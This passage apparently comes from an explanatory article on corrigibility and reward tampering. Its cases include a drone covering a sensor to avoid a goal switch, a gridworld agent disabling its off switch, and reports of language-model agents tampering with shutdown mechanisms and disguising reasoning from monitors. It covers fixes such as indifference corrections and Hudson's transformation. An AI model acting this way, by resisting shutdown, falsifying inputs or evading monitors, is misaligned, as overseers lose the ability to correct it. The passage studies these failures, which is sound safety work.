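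The Doom agent in *Self-Adapting Goals Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks* trained this way before it followed a rule for switching goals, so it could not have learned that losing health leads to a switch.

Training on episodes in which the goal switches could remove this protection, because it could teach the drone what it would gain by covering the sensor. Designers still have a good reason to do it, since it can also teach the drone to stay within reach of the station. The choice of algorithm may help. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning tends to ignore changes of goal, while some variants of Sarsa, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, tend to take them into account.

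### False readings and better evidence

Covering the sensor leaves the switching rule intact but gives it a false input. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this from changing the reward function. In their example, a self-driving car uses a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. An agent has less reason to falsify a reading it needs itself. If the drone relies on the same gauge to manage its charge, covering the gauge puts it at risk of running out, but it loses nothing by covering a sensor that only the switching rule uses.

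One remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the environment instead of on raw sensor readings. A switching rule could use the drone's own estimate of its charge, which would keep falling with each move even if the sensor were covered. But retraining can change how a network represents its beliefs. One network might store 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a rule written for one would do the opposite with the other.

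Another design treats the user's corrections as evidence about a single intended reward function that the agent cannot change. On the grid with rocks and diamonds, such an agent goes straight to the user to find out what to collect. Under assumptions similar to those above, its only reason to influence the corrections is to make them more informative. Seeking more informative corrections can still cause harm, for instance if the agent interrogates the user by force. The agent may also dismiss a valid correction if the designer has given it a wrong model of how corrections relate to what the user wants.

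### When the system changes what people want

An agent can look for the user's intended goal only if that goal stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers people whose preferences change, partly because of what the agent does.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores showing them −100 and doing nothing 10. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing 100. Suppose the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, doing nothing is better, because it totals 20 and showing him the theories totals −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, showing him the theories is better, because it totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and doing nothing totals 30.

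Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but it creates a different problem if Bob already believes the theories when the system is introduced. The system then keeps him believing them, and if he changed his mind, it would change his mind back. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he may say that he wants to stay as he is.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidate objectives.

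| Preferences that judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at that step | Can reward making people easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores earlier objections to being influenced |
| Those the person had at the start | Can lock preferences in or make the later person miserable |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving that course, and can still reward unwanted influence |
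| Those at that step, with a ban on influencing them | May leave little for the system to do |
| Those at that step, with no regard for later steps | Can still reward quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to decide which set is correct |
| All the preferences the person could have, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | May allow nothing but inaction |

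The paper concludes that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Its small examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail in practice.

Another pair of examples suggests that no formula could determine when influencing a person is acceptable. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her, but a nudge would give her energy and make her want more nudges. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's in its states, actions and rewards, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to influencing Bob. Including a person's preferences in the state doesn't solve the problem, because the designer still has to decide which preferences to use when evaluating each step.

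### Paying the agent for what it loses

Indifference methods try to remove the agent's reasons for influencing its goal without requiring anyone to understand the whole reward function. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that first hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to people who wear them. The robot loses 1 if it asks for identification, or if a human spot check, which only 1% of customers face, finds a mistake. Each drink earns 1 if the customer has a wristband and loses 1 otherwise. The robot expects about 0.50 per customer if it gives wristbands to those who look old enough, but 0.99 if it gives them to everybody.

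Their remedy for a change from reward R to reward R′ is a single correction at the moment of the change:

correction = best expected future reward under R − expected future reward under R′

When the robot moves to the bar, the correction cancels any gain it expected from selling more drinks. The drone would get a similar correction at the switch. It could have made three more deliveries after that, worth 3, and it expects 7.15 from charging, so the correction is 3 − 7.15 = −4.15. Carrying on without covering the sensor is then worth 3 − 4.15 + 7.15 = 6, the same as if the goal never changed. Covering the sensor is still worth 5, so the drone doesn't cover it.

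Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent with this correction acts optimally for R before the change and for R′ afterwards. This is also the method's main drawback, because the drone does nothing to prepare for the switch. The correction also depends on accurate estimates. If the program overestimates the lost deliveries by one, the drone gains by causing the switch. Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that, because the correction leaves the agent's expected reward unchanged, an agent could delete it without expecting to lose anything, so they suggest making the correction slightly too generous.

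They also propose basing the reward on an event that the agent can't influence, such as whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. This works for the concert because the answer depends only on the customer's age. It would not suit the drone, because its goal would then depend on the charge it would have had on some default route rather than on whether it needs to recharge now.

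### Interruptions and off switches

Turning an agent off is an extreme change of goal. In the off-switch test by Leike and colleagues, the direct route to a goal square crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. A button on a longer route disables the tile. As in their box test, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode can last 100 steps. If the direct route takes 6 steps and the route past the button takes 12, going directly scores 44 or −100, an average of −28. Pressing the button first scores 38, so the reward favours disabling the off switch.

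In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if interruptions in training don't stop it from eventually learning the policy that would be best without them. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Q-learning meets this definition under certain conditions on how it explores. As with hindsight relabelling, Q-learning can learn from actions the agent would not have chosen, including those an operator imposes. But this result covers only interruptions that override the agent's actions, so it doesn't apply to a tile that holds the agent in place.

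More recent research concerns corrigibility, which roughly means that an agent accepts correction and shutdown and doesn't manipulate the people who request them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) shows on a similar grid why two obvious fixes fail. An agent penalised for refusing a shutdown request takes a detour to press the button that prevents requests, and an agent rewarded for accepting one goes back and forth over the tile that triggers them.

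Hudson instead gives the agent a way to refuse any change of goal without penalty. The agent's reward for an action is the value it predicts the action would have if it refused all changes, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent gets this reward as soon as it chooses, and its discount factor is 0, so later rewards don't affect its choice. With a bonus of 0.1, and provided the drone accepts the switch, carrying on is worth 6.1, recharging 4.1 and covering the sensor 5.1. The drone therefore carries on and then obeys the rule, as it would with Armstrong and O'Rourke's correction.

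Hudson proves that, for goals that assign no value to their own survival, the new goal performs as well as the original until the first request arrives. However, if covering the sensor took no time, it would be worth as much as carrying on, so Hudson recommends ensuring that interference always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. An agent that always accepts changes never sees the results of refusing, so its predictions of those results must come from another source. In gridworld experiments, standard training produced agents that resisted changes, while the transformed goals worked as intended. Applying the idea through a prompt also made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning to keep a monitor from shutting them down.

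*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a theorem about environments in which an agent can, among other things, shut itself down or replace its reward with a higher constant. According to the theorem, no single reward whose discounted sum the agent maximises can meet all five standard criteria for corrigibility in every such environment. The theorem requires a discount factor above 0, so it does not apply to Hudson's agent, which considers only its immediate reward.

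Researchers disagree about the criteria. In Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem, an agent must not prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing it, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down. Similarly, a drone with a failing motor should report the fault, even if doing so ends its deliveries.

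*ShutdownMod* (2026) cites evidence that some language-model agents tamper with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Tests of this behaviour usually rely on fixed scenarios, which can leak into training data. *ShutdownMod* instead replays recordings of agents at work and inserts a shutdown request at different points, so evaluators can test how an agent responds both early in a task and near its end.
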